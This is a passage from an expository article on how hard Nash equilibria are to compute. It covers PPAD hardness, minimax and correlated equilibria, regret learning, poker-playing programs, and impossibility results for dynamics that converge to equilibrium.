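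The assumptions behind such results have become weaker over time. According to Garg, Pandey and Srinivasan (2015) in *Revisiting the Cryptographic Hardness of Finding a Nash Equilibrium*, Nir Bitansky, Omer Paneth and Alon Rosen gave the first one in 2015. They assumed a strong form of indistinguishability obfuscation, a method of scrambling programs so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled version came from. Few cryptographers would have considered this assumption conservative. Later proofs assumed the hardness of learning with errors (LWE), the problem of recovering hidden numbers from many linear equations with small random errors. Much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on its difficulty. In *Lossy Correlation Intractability and PPAD Hardness from Sub-exponential LWE*, Jawale and Khurana (2020) assumed that LWE is hard even for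 algorithms allowed considerably more than polynomial time. Under that assumption, they reduced counting a formula's satisfying assignments to End-of-the-Line.

Chen, Freitag and colleagues (2025), in *Unambiguous SNARGs for P from LWE with Applications to PPAD Hardness*, derived PPAD-hardness assuming only that LWE has no polynomial-time algorithm and that a second, widely believed assumption holds. Batziou, Hollender and colleagues (2026), in *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail*, describe the second assumption as the average-case hardness of certain computations that run in polynomial time within a fixed limit on memory. They also report that Arka Rai Choudhuri derived PPAD-hardness in 2026 from the hardness of another standard lattice problem, the short integer solution problem, without using public-key encryption.

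All these results might share a weakness, because they establish hardness for a special case of End-of-the-Line in which the graph should contain a single path and a counter that rises at every step. *TFNP in the Random Oracle Model* (Fleming, Göös and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPAD is hard on average in the random oracle model, with no further assumption. In this model everyone can query the same randomly chosen function, an idealization that cryptographers often use in place of a real hash function. The paper gives an efficient way to generate instances that any algorithm making polynomially many queries has only a negligible chance of solving. It also shows that the single-path special case does not share this property, because a solver with unlimited computing power between queries needs only polynomially many of them. The paper's evidence that PPAD is hard therefore does not depend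 on the earlier constructions.

Whether standard cryptographic assumptions can replace the random function in the proof remains an open problem. A real hash function has a short description that an algorithm could inspect, so hardness against algorithms that can only query the function does not in general carry over.

Average-case hardness addresses the objection that hard instances might be too rare to encounter, because someone could deliberately generate many of them. The reduction would turn each one into a game whose equilibrium nobody could feasibly compute. But the reduction builds these games from gates and lawyers, so their difficulty is little evidence that equilibria are hard to find in an auction, a poker hand or a game with random payoffs.

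## Which equilibria can be computed

### Two-player zero-sum games

The hardness results concern exact or nearly exact equilibria of arbitrary games, but some related problems are easier. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain always equals the other's loss, and a computer can find an exact equilibrium in polynomial time. Matching Pennies can be treated as a zero-sum game. Its payoffs add up to 1, but subtracting 1/2 from each makes them add up to 0 without changing either player's preferences.

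In 1928, more than twenty years before Nash's theorem, John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem, which states that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value v. One player has a mixed strategy that earns at least v on average whatever the opponent does, and the opponent has one that holds the first player to at most v on average. Any two such strategies form a Nash equilibrium, because neither player can improve their average result by changing only their own strategy.

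Let A(i, j) be the amount that the column player pays the row player when they choose actions i and j. The row player looks for probabilities p₁, …, pₙ that make v as large as possible subject to

p₁A(1, j) + … + pₙA(n, j) ≥ v for every action j of the opponent.

No unknown multiplies another, so this is a linear program. The column player faces a similar program, which reverses the inequality and minimizes v. The two programs have the same optimal value by the duality theorem of linear programming, which proves the minimax theorem without using Brouwer's or Kakutani's fixed-point theorems.

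Suppose the mismatcher pays the matcher 3 when both coins show heads, 1 when both show tails, and nothing otherwise. A matcher who plays heads with probability p expects to receive 3p against heads and 1 − p against tails. The smaller of these is largest at p = 1/4, where both equal 3/4. A mismatcher who plays heads with probability q expects to pay 3q against heads and 1 − q against tails. The larger of these is smallest at q = 1/4, where both again equal 3/4.

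The method works because a player can prepare for the worst case without guessing what the opponent will do. In other games, an opponent who pursues their own payoff need not do the most harmful thing, so the two players' problems can't be solved separately. Some of these games are close to zero-sum in that the sum of the two payoff tables has constant rank, meaning that a fixed number of rows generates all the others. (In a zero-sum game the rank is zero.) For games of constant rank, *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (Chen, Deng and Teng, 2007) cites an algorithm by Ravi Kannan and Thorsten Theobald that finds ε-equilibria in time polynomial in the size of the game and in 1/ε. However, Ruta Mehta proved in 2014 that finding exact equilibria is PPAD-hard even for some constant ranks.

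### Correlated equilibrium

Letting the players coordinate their randomness also makes the problem linear. Robert Aumann proposed the idea in 1974, and a traffic light is the usual illustration. Two drivers meet at a crossing, and each can go or stop. A driver who goes while the other stops gets 1, a driver who stops gets 0, and if both go, they crash and get −9 each. The game has two pure Nash equilibria, each favoring one driver. In the third equilibrium, which is mixed, each driver independently goes with probability 0.1, so they crash in one of every hundred meetings on average, and each has an expected payoff of 0.

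Suppose a traffic light shows green to one driver and red to the other, with each driver equally likely to get green. A driver who sees green knows that the other sees red and does better by going, while a driver who sees red would crash by going. Both obey the light out of self-interest, so nobody crashes and each has an expected payoff of 0.5.

In general, a correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over combinations of actions. A mediator draws a combination from it and tells each player only their own part, and no player can gain by disobeying. Let x(i, j) be the probability that the mediator draws the pair (i, j), and let A(i, j) now be the row player's payoff in any two-player game. The row player obeys if

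Σⱼ x(i, j) · [A(i, j) − A(i′, j)] ≥ 0 for every recommended action i and every alternative i′.

The column player's conditions have the same form. Both players' conditions are linear in x, so linear programming finds a solution in polynomial time. With 1,000 actions per player, there are a million unknowns and about two million of these inequalities.

A Nash equilibrium is a solution in which the players randomize independently, so that x(i, j) = pᵢqⱼ. This requirement makes the problem nonlinear, which is why Nash equilibria are harder to compute than correlated equilibria. Independence also makes it harder to find an equilibrium that maximizes the players' total payoff, which is another linear program for correlated equilibria but NP-hard for Nash equilibria.

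Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, so Nash's theorem guarantees that a correlated equilibrium exists. In 1989, Sergiu Hart and David Schmeidler published a proof of existence that does not need Nash's theorem, only the minimax theorem.

In games with many players, the payoff table is exponentially large, and an algorithm may have to look up entries one at a time. Randomized algorithms then need far fewer look-ups to find an approximate correlated equilibrium than a well-supported approximate Nash equilibrium, and this difference doesn't depend on any unproven assumption. Rubinstein (2015), in *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium*, reports that Hart and Noam Nisan found a randomized algorithm for ε-correlated equilibrium whose number of look-ups is polynomial in the number of players and in 1/ε. Yakov Babichenko showed that every randomized algorithm for the Nash problem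 needs exponentially many look-ups.

Roughgarden thinks the complexity results favor correlated equilibrium for some predictive purposes. A critic could reply that the concept assumes a shared signal, such as a traffic light, which many players don't have.

### Playing to minimize regret

Repeated play can take the place of the light. After T rounds, a player's average regret is

the maximum over actions a of (1/T) Σₜ [u(a, bₜ) − u(aₜ, bₜ)],

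where u is the player's payoff, aₜ is the action the player chose in round t, and bₜ stands for the others' actions in that round. It measures how much better the best single action would have done in hindsight. One rule for keeping it low is regret matching, which Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell introduced. The player keeps a running total, for each action, of how much more that action would have earned, and then chooses among the actions with positive totals in proportion to those totals. Whatever the others do, the player's expected average regret is at most a constant divided by √T, so four times as many rounds halve the bound.

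If every player's average regret is at most ε, the frequencies with which the combinations of actions occurred form an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. This means that if a combination were drawn with these frequencies, no player could gain more than ε by committing to a fixed action in advance while the others followed the draw. This condition is weaker than correlated equilibrium because players must decide whether to disobey before they hear their recommended action from the draw. If players also track their regret for not replacing one particular action with another, the frequencies approach correlated equilibrium.

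Such play need not lead to a Nash equilibrium. If two drivers take turns going and stopping, each averages 0.5 and has no regret, since always going would average −4 and always stopping would average 0. But if each independently went half the time, they would crash in a quarter of their meetings and average −2, and either could gain 2 on average by always stopping.

In two-player zero-sum games, the players' average strategies do form an approximate Nash equilibrium when both players have low regret. Let v̄ be the row player's average payoff over all rounds, and let each player's average regret be at most ε. Then no row action earns more than v̄ + ε against the column player's average strategy, and no column action holds the row player's payoff below v̄ − ε against the row player's average strategy. If both use their average strategies, the row player's payoff lies between these limits, so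 neither player can gain more than 2ε by deviating. Regret matching can make ε arbitrarily small, so this argument is also a constructive proof of the minimax theorem.

### Approximate equilibria of general games

A very rough approximate Nash equilibrium is easy to find in any two-player game. Daskalakis, Aranyak Mehta and Papadimitriou's method starts with any action i for the row player, then finds the column player's best response j to i and the row player's best response k to j. The row player mixes i and k equally, and the column player plays j. If payoffs are between 0 and 1, neither player can gain more than 1/2 by switching strategies, because the row player plays a best response to j half the time, and j is a best response to the row player's action half the time. This proves that every such game has a 1/2-equilibrium without using a fixed-point theorem.

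Improving on 1/2 has been slow. Haralampos Tsaknakis and Paul Spirakis reached 0.3393 by repeatedly adjusting both players' strategies to reduce the larger of their possible gains from deviating. That remained the best guarantee for fifteen years, until *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for 1/3-Approximate Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games* (Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Markakis, 2022) reached 1/3. In October 2026, *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) lowered it to about 0.3095. All three guarantees allow an arbitrarily small extra error. A player who could gain 31 percent of the payoff range by deviating has little reason not to do so, so economists cannot yet use the results of these algorithms as predictions.

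For smaller ε the best general method depends on Nash's theorem. Lipton, Markakis and Mehta (2003), in *Playing Large Games using Simple Strategies*, proved that if both players have n actions, then for every k ≥ 12 ln n / ε² there is an ε-equilibrium in which each player chooses uniformly from a list of k actions, with repeats allowed. Their proof starts from an exact equilibrium, which Nash's theorem guarantees. If each player's list is drawn at random from that player's equilibrium strategy, an action's average payoff against a list is unlikely to differ much from its payoff against the original strategy, and the chance of a large error falls exponentially with k. About 2n payoffs must be kept accurate, so a k proportional to ln n is enough to bring the total chance of failure below 1, which means that at least one pair of lists gives an ε-equilibrium.

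An algorithm can look for that pair without knowing the exact equilibrium, by testing every pair of lists of length k. The number of pairs grows roughly as n to the power 24 ln n / ε². For fixed ε this is quasi-polynomial, meaning the exponent grows only logarithmically with n.

The bound is no help at ordinary sizes. With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, it gives k of about 8,290, but no strategy can use more than 1,000 different actions. The search would cover about 10²⁷⁵⁰ pairs of lists, while trying every pair of action sets, which finds an exact equilibrium, covers only about 10⁶⁰² pairs. Summing the same error probabilities more carefully reduces k to about 1,850, which is still too large. At this ε, the published bound is smaller than the number of actions only when n exceeds about 11,200. The theorem matters for what it implies about how running time grows. If finding an ε-approximate equilibrium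 for two players were PPAD-hard at some constant ε, every problem in PPAD would have a quasi-polynomial algorithm.

Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, showed that the search is close to the best possible for some constant ε. He assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD, which states that solving End-of-the-Line with circuits of size m takes roughly 2ᵐ time, up to small factors in the exponent. His reduction turns such an instance into a game with about N = 2^√m actions per player. Since N raised to the power log₂ N is 2ᵐ, an algorithm that solved the game much faster than quasi-polynomial time would violate the hypothesis. The theorem gives no explicit value for ε, so polynomial time might still suffice for, say, ε = 0.1. The problem is harder with many players. Rubinstein had already proved in 2015 that finding an ε-approximate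 equilibrium is PPAD-complete for some constant ε, even when every player has two actions and interacts with only three others.

### The PCP-for-PPAD conjecture in 2026

Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein (2015), in *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?*, had hoped to prove the two-player lower bound another way, using a conjecture about generalized circuits. A generalized circuit is a network of arithmetic gates whose outputs may feed back into its inputs, like the networks in the reduction from paths to games. Finding values that approximately satisfy every gate is PPAD-complete. The conjecture, known as "PCP for PPAD", is that the task remains PPAD-hard even when a small constant fraction of the gates may fail completely. It is named after the PCP theorem, a similar result about NP and probabilistically checkable proofs.

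Rubinstein's 2016 proof did not need the conjecture, which found other uses. In April 2026, *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues) still called it unproven, and showed that it holds if and only if a natural problem about market prices is hard for some constant error. The fraction of failures the conjecture permits cannot be too large, because *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (2026) gives explicit fractions above which particular versions of the circuit problem have polynomial-time algorithms.

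OpenAI has since claimed, in a preprint dated September 25, 2026, to have proved a stronger form of the conjecture, in which the circuit is only slightly larger than the End-of-the-Line instance it encodes. Specialists have not yet relied on the proof. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland–Zeckhauser Models* (Panageas, Shein and colleagues, 2026) mentions the announcement but still states its own theorem as conditional on the conjecture. If the proof is correct, it gives a second derivation of the quasi-polynomial lower bound, but that derivation still assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD.

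That assumption may be in doubt. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026) lists the PCP preprint and another from OpenAI's mathematics release, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*. The original hypothesis concerns satisfiability. Searching for the end of a path can be written as a satisfiability problem of about the same size as the circuits, so a large enough saving on satisfiability, such as an algorithm running in time 2 to the power m^0.9, would also refute the PPAD version and remove the basis of Rubinstein's lower bound. A smaller saving might not refute the PPAD version. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, nobody has independently verified the release's claims, and some of its proofs lack a machine-checked version.

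### Random games and perturbed games

Equilibria are usually easy to compute in games with random payoffs. Suppose both players have n actions and every payoff is an independent draw from a continuous distribution. A pair of actions is a pure equilibrium if each is the best response to the other, which has probability 1/n². Since there are n² pairs, a game has one pure equilibrium on average, and about 63 percent of large games have at least one. Imre Bárány, Santosh Vempala and Adrian Vetta showed that with high probability a large random game has an equilibrium in which each player uses at most two actions. An algorithm that tries small sets of actions first therefore finishes quickly on most such games. Their proof that these simple equilibria are likely to exist does not rely on Nash's theorem.

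An algorithm that is fast with high probability can still be slow on average, because rare games can take long enough to dominate the average running time. *Finding a Nash equilibrium of a random win-lose game* (2025) gives an algorithm with polynomial expected running time for random games whose payoffs are all 0 or 1, for nearly all values of the probability that a payoff is 1. Whether the same is possible for normally or uniformly distributed payoffs remains open.

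Approximate equilibria are even easier to find when payoffs are random. Suppose each player has 1,000 actions, payoffs are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and both players choose all actions with equal probability. Each action then earns close to 0.5 on average, and the best typically earns about 0.53. Uniform play is therefore an ε-equilibrium for ε of about 0.03, far better than the best polynomial-time guarantee for arbitrary games.

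In many areas of computing, small random changes make the worst cases easy, as they do for the slow cases of the simplex method. Chen, Deng and Teng showed that adding polynomially small noise to the payoffs of two-player games does not make equilibria easy to compute in this way, unless randomized algorithms can solve PPAD. An exact equilibrium of the perturbed game is an approximate equilibrium of the original, with an error comparable to the noise, and they had already proved that approximations this precise are hard to find.

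The same argument fails for noise of constant size, since an approximate equilibrium with constant error can be found in quasi-polynomial time. Boodaghians, Brakensiek and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Complexity of 2-player Nash Equilibria*, nevertheless proved that finding an exact equilibrium remains PPAD-hard, under randomized reductions, after constant-size noise is added to every payoff. They built a random zero-sum game into their hard instances. In every equilibrium of such a game, each player randomizes over many actions, so the noise in individual payoffs can average out without destroying the encoded problem.

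So hard games can stay hard under a good deal of noise, even though completely random games are mostly easy. Neither result establishes how hard the games people want to solve are. Chen, Deng and Teng caution that smoothed hardness need not mean that game problems are hard in practice.

### Poker

Poker is the best-known case of researchers computing near-equilibria for a game that people really play. Hidden cards make bluffing necessary, so good strategies are mixed. A table with one row for every complete plan of play would be too large to write out. In 2007 Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced counterfactual regret minimization, which avoids the table by running a separate regret-matching rule at each decision point. The method weights the regret there by the probability that chance and the opponents' choices lead to that point. They proved that a player's total regret is at most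 the sum of these local regrets, so driving all of them down makes the players' average strategies approach equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game.

In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues used a faster variant to solve two-player limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes and about 10¹³ distinct decision points. Against their program, Cepheus, even a perfect opponent would win on average less than a thousandth of a big blind (the larger compulsory bet) per hand. An opponent could play for a lifetime without reliably telling this strategy from an exact equilibrium.

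No-limit poker, where players choose their bet sizes, is far too large to solve the same way. Libratus, built by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, computed a strategy for a simplified version of the two-player game, then re-solved situations in finer detail as they arose during play. In January 2017 it beat four top professionals over 120,000 hands. The equilibrium guarantee is weaker than in limit hold'em, because nobody could measure how far the simplification had moved its strategy from equilibrium in the full game. Equilibrium was still a sensible aim, because in a two-player zero-sum game a player who follows an equilibrium strategy and alternates seats cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does. This follows from von Neumann's theorem, and the algorithms that approach such an equilibrium do not rely on Nash's.

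Equilibrium-based methods for two players have kept improving. They long had little success at Stratego, a two-player zero-sum board game in which players hide the identity of their pieces. DeepMind's DeepNash reached the level of strong human experts in 2022, and in November 2025 Samuel Sokota and colleagues reported a program that played far better than the best humans after training that cost a few thousand dollars. The program combined learning from self-play with search during the game.

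Nash's theorem implies that six-player poker has an equilibrium, but counterfactual regret minimization is not guaranteed to approach one. Finding an equilibrium might not help much, because players who compute equilibria separately may choose different ones, as in Nash's matching example. Even if everyone chooses the same equilibrium, a player who follows it can lose money when two opponents deviate at once.

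Brown and Sandholm used the method anyway in Pluribus, a program that learned a strategy by playing against copies of itself and refined it by search during each hand. In 2019 it beat elite professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em, including in a trial of 10,000 hands against five of them at a time. They judged the program by its winnings because they had no proof that it was near an equilibrium. It may have succeeded partly because poker players are not allowed to collude and often fold until only two remain. Self-play alone was not enough for playing with people in Diplomacy, a seven-player game of negotiated alliances. Meta's Cicero kept its planning close to a model of how humans play, and in 2022 it finished in the top tenth of participants who had played more than one game in an online Diplomacy league.

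## Whether players can be expected to reach an equilibrium

### The laptop objection

Computer scientists often credit Kamal Jain, then a researcher at Microsoft, with the remark that if your laptop cannot find an equilibrium, neither can the market. The remark is quoted second-hand, but Daskalakis and colleagues put the argument behind it in print in 2009. They wrote that nobody should take an equilibrium concept seriously as a prediction unless it can be computed efficiently. If the fastest computers would need lifetimes of the universe to find an equilibrium, they thought it "ludicrous to expect" that people would arrive at one in real life. Papadimitriou made the same point to Communications of the ACM, asking how a market, which is only a group of people, could find what those computers cannot.

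A computer could in principle imitate, step by step, any procedure that people in a market follow, however complicated. If people quickly reached an equilibrium in every game, the imitation would be a fast algorithm for finding one in every game, and the hardness results make such an algorithm very unlikely. This is a reason to doubt that players always reach an equilibrium, but not a reason to doubt a prediction about a particular game whose equilibrium is easy to find.

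Roughgarden traces this kind of criticism back at least to Michael Rabin, who in 1957 described a game with a winning strategy that no computer could play. Player one names a whole number i, player two hears it and names a number j, and player one then names a number k. Player one wins if g(k) = i + j, where g is a fixed function that a computer can calculate. Rabin chose g so that infinitely many numbers are never values of g, but no program can list infinitely many of these missing numbers. Player two can always win by choosing j so that i + j is a missing number. No program can make that choice for every i, because running it on larger and larger i would list infinitely many missing numbers. Rabin's game has infinitely many possible moves, so it falls outside Nash's theorem.

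### Small games and simple agents

Economists can reply that the games they study are small enough to solve quickly, even by exhaustive search, or have structure that makes an equilibrium easier to find. MIT News illustrated the hardness result with a soccer penalty kick, in which the kicker and goalkeeper each choose a side. That game is zero-sum with two actions per player, so its equilibrium is easy to compute. Professionals also seem to play close to it. In 2003, Ignacio Palacios-Huerta examined 1,417 penalty kicks and found that kickers scored about equally often on either side, as they would in equilibrium.

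Another reply is that many simple agents interacting may reach an equilibrium that a single agent could not calculate. *The Complexity of Coordination* reports that agents on a scale-free network, where a few members have very many connections, converge to an equilibrium within reasonable time. It concludes that computational complexity does not diminish the empirical relevance of Nash equilibrium. But if simulated agents reach an equilibrium quickly, the simulation is itself a fast algorithm for those games, so the games were not hard to begin with and this reply is a version of the first.

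The most common defense is that players will eventually learn to play an equilibrium. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026), a revised version of *Nash-convergence of Game Dynamics and Complexity*, summarizes this defense as "despite all, the players will eventually get there."

In some games, players will reach an equilibrium. Suppose drivers choose routes through a road network, and the delay on each road depends on how many drivers use it. For each road, add up the delays it would have with one user, with two users, and so on up to the current number, then add these sums over all the roads. When one driver switches routes, this total changes by exactly as much as that driver's travel time. If drivers switch one at a time and only to faster routes, the total keeps falling. They can never return to an earlier arrangement, so they must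 eventually stop at one where nobody can save time by switching, which is a pure equilibrium.

Roughgarden uses games of this kind, called congestion games, to show that a guarantee that players will eventually reach an equilibrium may have little practical value. Finding a pure equilibrium of a congestion game is at least as hard as every problem in PLS, a class of problems that involve searching for a solution no small change can improve. Players who keep switching strategies can also take an enormous number of steps to reach an equilibrium. In other games, it is unclear whether learning leads to an equilibrium at all.

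### Learning without knowing the other players' payoffs

In 2003 Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell studied learning rules they called uncoupled, in which a player's adjustments may depend on everything the other players do but not directly on their payoffs. Nash's map and regret matching are both uncoupled, as are most rules that could plausibly describe people.

Matching Pennies shows why this restriction matters. Suppose the matcher plays heads with probability p and the mismatcher plays heads with probability q. The matcher is indifferent between heads and tails when q is 1/2. If only the mismatcher's payoffs change, so that winning with heads pays 0.3 and winning with tails pays 0.7, the mismatcher is indifferent when p is 0.3, and the only equilibrium is p = 0.3 and q = 1/2. A continuous rule that leads players to this equilibrium must leave them at rest there. But the matcher's movements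 do not depend on the mismatcher's payoffs, so the matcher must also stand still at p = 0.3 and q = 1/2 in ordinary Matching Pennies. Other payoffs for the mismatcher give the same result for every other p, so the matcher must stand still whenever q is 1/2. By the same reasoning, the mismatcher must stand still whenever p is 1/2.

Close to the equilibrium of ordinary Matching Pennies, the players' probabilities are p = 1/2 + u and q = 1/2 + v, where u and v are small. If the rule is smooth, then to a first approximation u changes at a rate proportional to v alone, and v at a rate proportional to u alone, so neither player tends to correct their own deviation. The players circle the equilibrium if the two constants of proportionality have opposite signs, and most small deviations grow if the constants have the same sign. No choice of constants makes all deviations die out. Nash's map has this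 form, and players who follow it circle the equilibrium.

A rule might still move play toward equilibrium through effects that the first approximation leaves out. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that, under technical conditions that exclude this, no smooth, deterministic uncoupled rule converges to equilibrium in all games. Their proof uses games with three players who have two actions each.

Random experimentation gets around the theorem. Milionis and colleagues note that Hart and Mas-Colell found a stochastic uncoupled rule in 2006 that converges almost certainly to approximate equilibria. The same work includes a simpler rule for games that have a pure equilibrium. A player repeats their action if nobody has changed actions over the last two rounds and the action was a best response, and otherwise picks one at random. The players eventually reach a pure equilibrium and stay there. This resembles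 exhaustive search more than learning. Forty players with two actions each have about a trillion combinations of actions, and there may be only one equilibrium among them.

### How much the players would have to communicate

Hart and Yishay Mansour measured how long uncoupled learning must take by counting the bits players must exchange. They assumed that each player knows only their own payoff table, has unlimited computing power, and faithfully follows whatever procedure a designer proposes. A choice between two actions conveys at most one bit to the others, so n players with two actions each can exchange at most n bits per round. If finding an equilibrium requires B bits, they need at least B/n rounds. Hart and Mansour proved that B grows exponentially with n for exact Nash equilibria but only polynomially for correlated equilibria, where players may coordinate their randomness.

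Their theorem left open the possibility that players could quickly reach an approximate equilibrium. In 2016 Yakov Babichenko and Aviad Rubinstein ruled this out for some constant ε. Quanta Magazine's *In Game Theory, No Clear Path to Equilibrium* reports their conclusion that no method of adapting to earlier rounds converges efficiently to even an approximate Nash equilibrium in every game. With n players who have two actions each, the number of bits the players must exchange still grows exponentially with n. With two players who have N actions each, it grows at least as fast as some fixed power of N. It cannot grow exponentially with N, because the players could send each other their payoff tables, which have N² entries each. This is still far more than low regret requires, since good algorithms achieve low regret in a number of rounds that grows only with the logarithm of N.

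Like the proof of the PPAD result, this proof turns a path into a continuous function and then turns the function into a game. Babichenko and Rubinstein divided the information about the path between two parties so that neither can follow an arrow without information from the other. In the game, this information is divided in the same way among the players' payoffs, so to find an approximate equilibrium the players would have to exchange enough information to find an end of the path.

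These bounds do not rely on any unproven assumption about PPAD, because they count messages and allow unlimited computation. They do require payoffs to be private. If everyone knew everyone's payoffs, no communication would be necessary, but the players would still have to calculate an equilibrium from the payoff tables, which is the problem that PPAD-hardness concerns.

Like the hardness results, the communication bounds concern the worst case, so they do not rule out convergence in any particular market. The game theorist Roger Myerson told Quanta Magazine that economists often use equilibrium analysis to justify proposed reforms. After Babichenko and Rubinstein's result, economists who do so need to explain why the players of that particular game would reach its equilibrium.

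### The impossibility theorem of 2023

Players following an uncoupled rule adjust their strategies without using the other players' payoffs. Milionis and colleagues asked whether a rule using every player's payoffs could lead players to equilibrium, given unlimited time. They considered any continuous, deterministic rule whose next step depends only on the current mixed strategies, so their theorem does not cover players who randomize their adjustments or remember earlier rounds. They proved that for one particular game no such rule converges, in a demanding sense, to exactly the set of Nash equilibria. The work appeared as a preprint in 2022 and in a journal in 2023.

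The game comes from a 1986 paper by Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens. In each cell the row player's payoff comes first.

| Row player's action | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 | Column plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| 2 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| 3 | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Six of the nine cells are pure equilibria: (1, 1), (1, 3), (2, 3), (2, 2), (3, 2) and (3, 1), with the row player's action listed first. Each differs from the next, and the last from the first, in only one player's action. If that player mixes the two actions in any proportion, the result is also an equilibrium. The equilibria therefore form a closed loop with six sides in the four-dimensional space of mixed strategies.

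The proof uses the fact that the loop has a hole and the space does not. Suppose a rule carried every starting point into a thin tube around the loop and kept it there. Within the whole space, one can shrink a copy of the loop continuously to a point. Applying the rule for long enough to every stage of this shrinking would move all the stages into the tube. The copy would then shrink to a point without leaving the tube, which is impossible because the tube surrounds a hole. The classical proof of Brouwer's theorem relies on a similar fact about a disk and its rim. Milionis and colleagues made the argument precise with the Conley index, an algebraic measure of the shape of the sets that a process approaches.

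Allowing approximate equilibria does not remove the problem. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the paper's computations show that the set of ε-equilibria is a thickened loop that still has a hole for ε up to about 0.09, and that the hole closes somewhere between 0.09 and 0.12. For a suitable smaller ε, games with slightly different payoffs have the same problem, so the failure does not depend on the payoffs having exact values.

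The theorem is weaker than it first appears because it uses a strict definition of convergence. In the Kohlberg–Mertens game, suppose a rule moves the players straight toward (1, 1) and slows to a halt at any equilibrium on the way. Play then approaches an equilibrium from every starting point. But small errors could nudge the players around the loop of equilibria and then off it, and the rule would take them back to (1, 1). The players could repeat this circuit forever, each time passing through states that are not equilibria. Milionis and colleagues do not count a rule as convergent if it allows such a circuit however small the errors are.

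Biggar and colleagues define convergence in several ways. The weakest definition requires only that play from every starting point approach a Nash equilibrium. A stronger one, uniform convergence, also requires a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls whenever the players are not at an equilibrium. The strictest further requires that every equilibrium be a resting point and that the Lyapunov function have the same value at all equilibria that are connected to one another. The 2023 theorem applies only to the strictest definition. In the example, distance from (1, 1) is a Lyapunov function, but its value varies around the loop.

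The exact form of the theorem also requires a degenerate game. A two-player game is nondegenerate if no mixed strategy has more best responses than the number of actions it uses. The Kohlberg–Mertens game is degenerate because all three of the column player's actions are best responses to the row player's action 2. Games with payoffs drawn at random from a continuous distribution are almost never degenerate, and Milionis and colleagues showed that every nondegenerate game has a rule that converges in their demanding sense.

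### The Impossibility Conjecture

The rule for nondegenerate games is to choose one Nash equilibrium in advance and have the players move toward it in a straight line. In Matching Pennies, each step might cover a tenth of the remaining distance. If both players started with a 0.8 probability of heads, they would move to 0.77, then to 0.743, and would approach 1/2 without the circling that Nash's map produces. The rule is not uncoupled, because the matcher's target depends on the mismatcher's payoffs. If winning with heads paid the mismatcher 0.3 and winning with tails paid 0.7, the matcher would have to move toward 0.3 instead of 1/2.

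This is not learning, because whoever writes down the rule must already know an equilibrium. Biggar and colleagues wanted a principled way to exclude it and settled on local tractability. A rule is locally tractable if, from any point, someone can compute its next step in time polynomial in the size of the game's description. Players may still need exponentially many steps to reach an equilibrium, so this is a modest requirement for a rule that is supposed to describe people.

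If every game had a locally tractable rule of the straight-line kind, then P would equal PPAD. The proof computes the rule's direction at a single point. An equilibrium must lie on the line through that point in that direction, and an efficient algorithm can find it. In a two-player game, the equilibrium conditions along a line are quadratic inequalities in one variable, which are easy to solve. In Matching Pennies, the step from 0.8 to 0.77 gives the line on which both players have the same probability of heads. The only point on that line where neither player has a reason to deviate is where both play heads with probability 1/2. Finding an equilibrium in a given flat region is easy when the region's dimension is fixed, but NP-hard when the dimension grows as a power of the game's size.

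In a second family of convergent rules, players reach each equilibrium from its own set of starting points. A nondegenerate game has an odd number of equilibria, and the construction orders them along some direction. It then divides the strategy space into chambers separated by thin walls, so that each chamber and each wall contains one equilibrium. Players go to the equilibrium in the chamber or wall where they start. To keep the movement continuous, the rule bends their paths slightly when there is more than one chamber.

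This bending shows whether the game has just one equilibrium. If it does, the direction at every point leads exactly to that equilibrium. If there are several, the direction at a randomly chosen point almost certainly misses them all. An efficient version of the rule would therefore give an efficient randomized test for uniqueness. Testing for uniqueness is NP-hard, so every problem in NP would then have an efficient randomized algorithm, which complexity theorists consider very unlikely.

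The third result covers uniformly convergent rules of any form, provided that the next step and the Lyapunov function are both efficient to compute. If every nondegenerate game had such a rule, PPAD would equal CLS, a class contained in it. Problems in CLS are like End-of-the-Line, but with a counter that falls along every arrow, as the Lyapunov function falls along the players' path. So if PPAD differs from CLS, some nondegenerate game has no such rule. That assumption is stronger than the straight-line result's assumption that PPAD differs from P, because P lies inside CLS and PPAD could equal CLS without equaling P.

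Biggar and colleagues would like to prove something more general. Their Impossibility Conjecture is that if every game has a locally tractable rule that leads from every starting point to a Nash equilibrium, then P equals PPAD. The obvious proof would follow the rule until it reaches an equilibrium, but that could take exponentially many steps, and an exponential-time method for finding equilibria would not imply that P equals PPAD. A proof would have to derive this equality from the ease of computing each step, even though the players may need exponentially many steps. The main evidence for the conjecture is that economists, mathematicians and computer scientists have looked for such a rule for more than seventy years without finding one.

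The authors also explain why a proof may take a long time to find. They describe a contest between Bob, who is limited to polynomial time, and Alice, whose computing power is unlimited. Alice claims to have a convergent rule for some game. Bob names points one after another, and she tells him where her rule takes the players from each. Bob wins if he can then name an approximate equilibrium, at a precision for which finding one is PPAD-complete. Alice wins if he fails and she can produce a complete convergent rule that agrees with all her answers.

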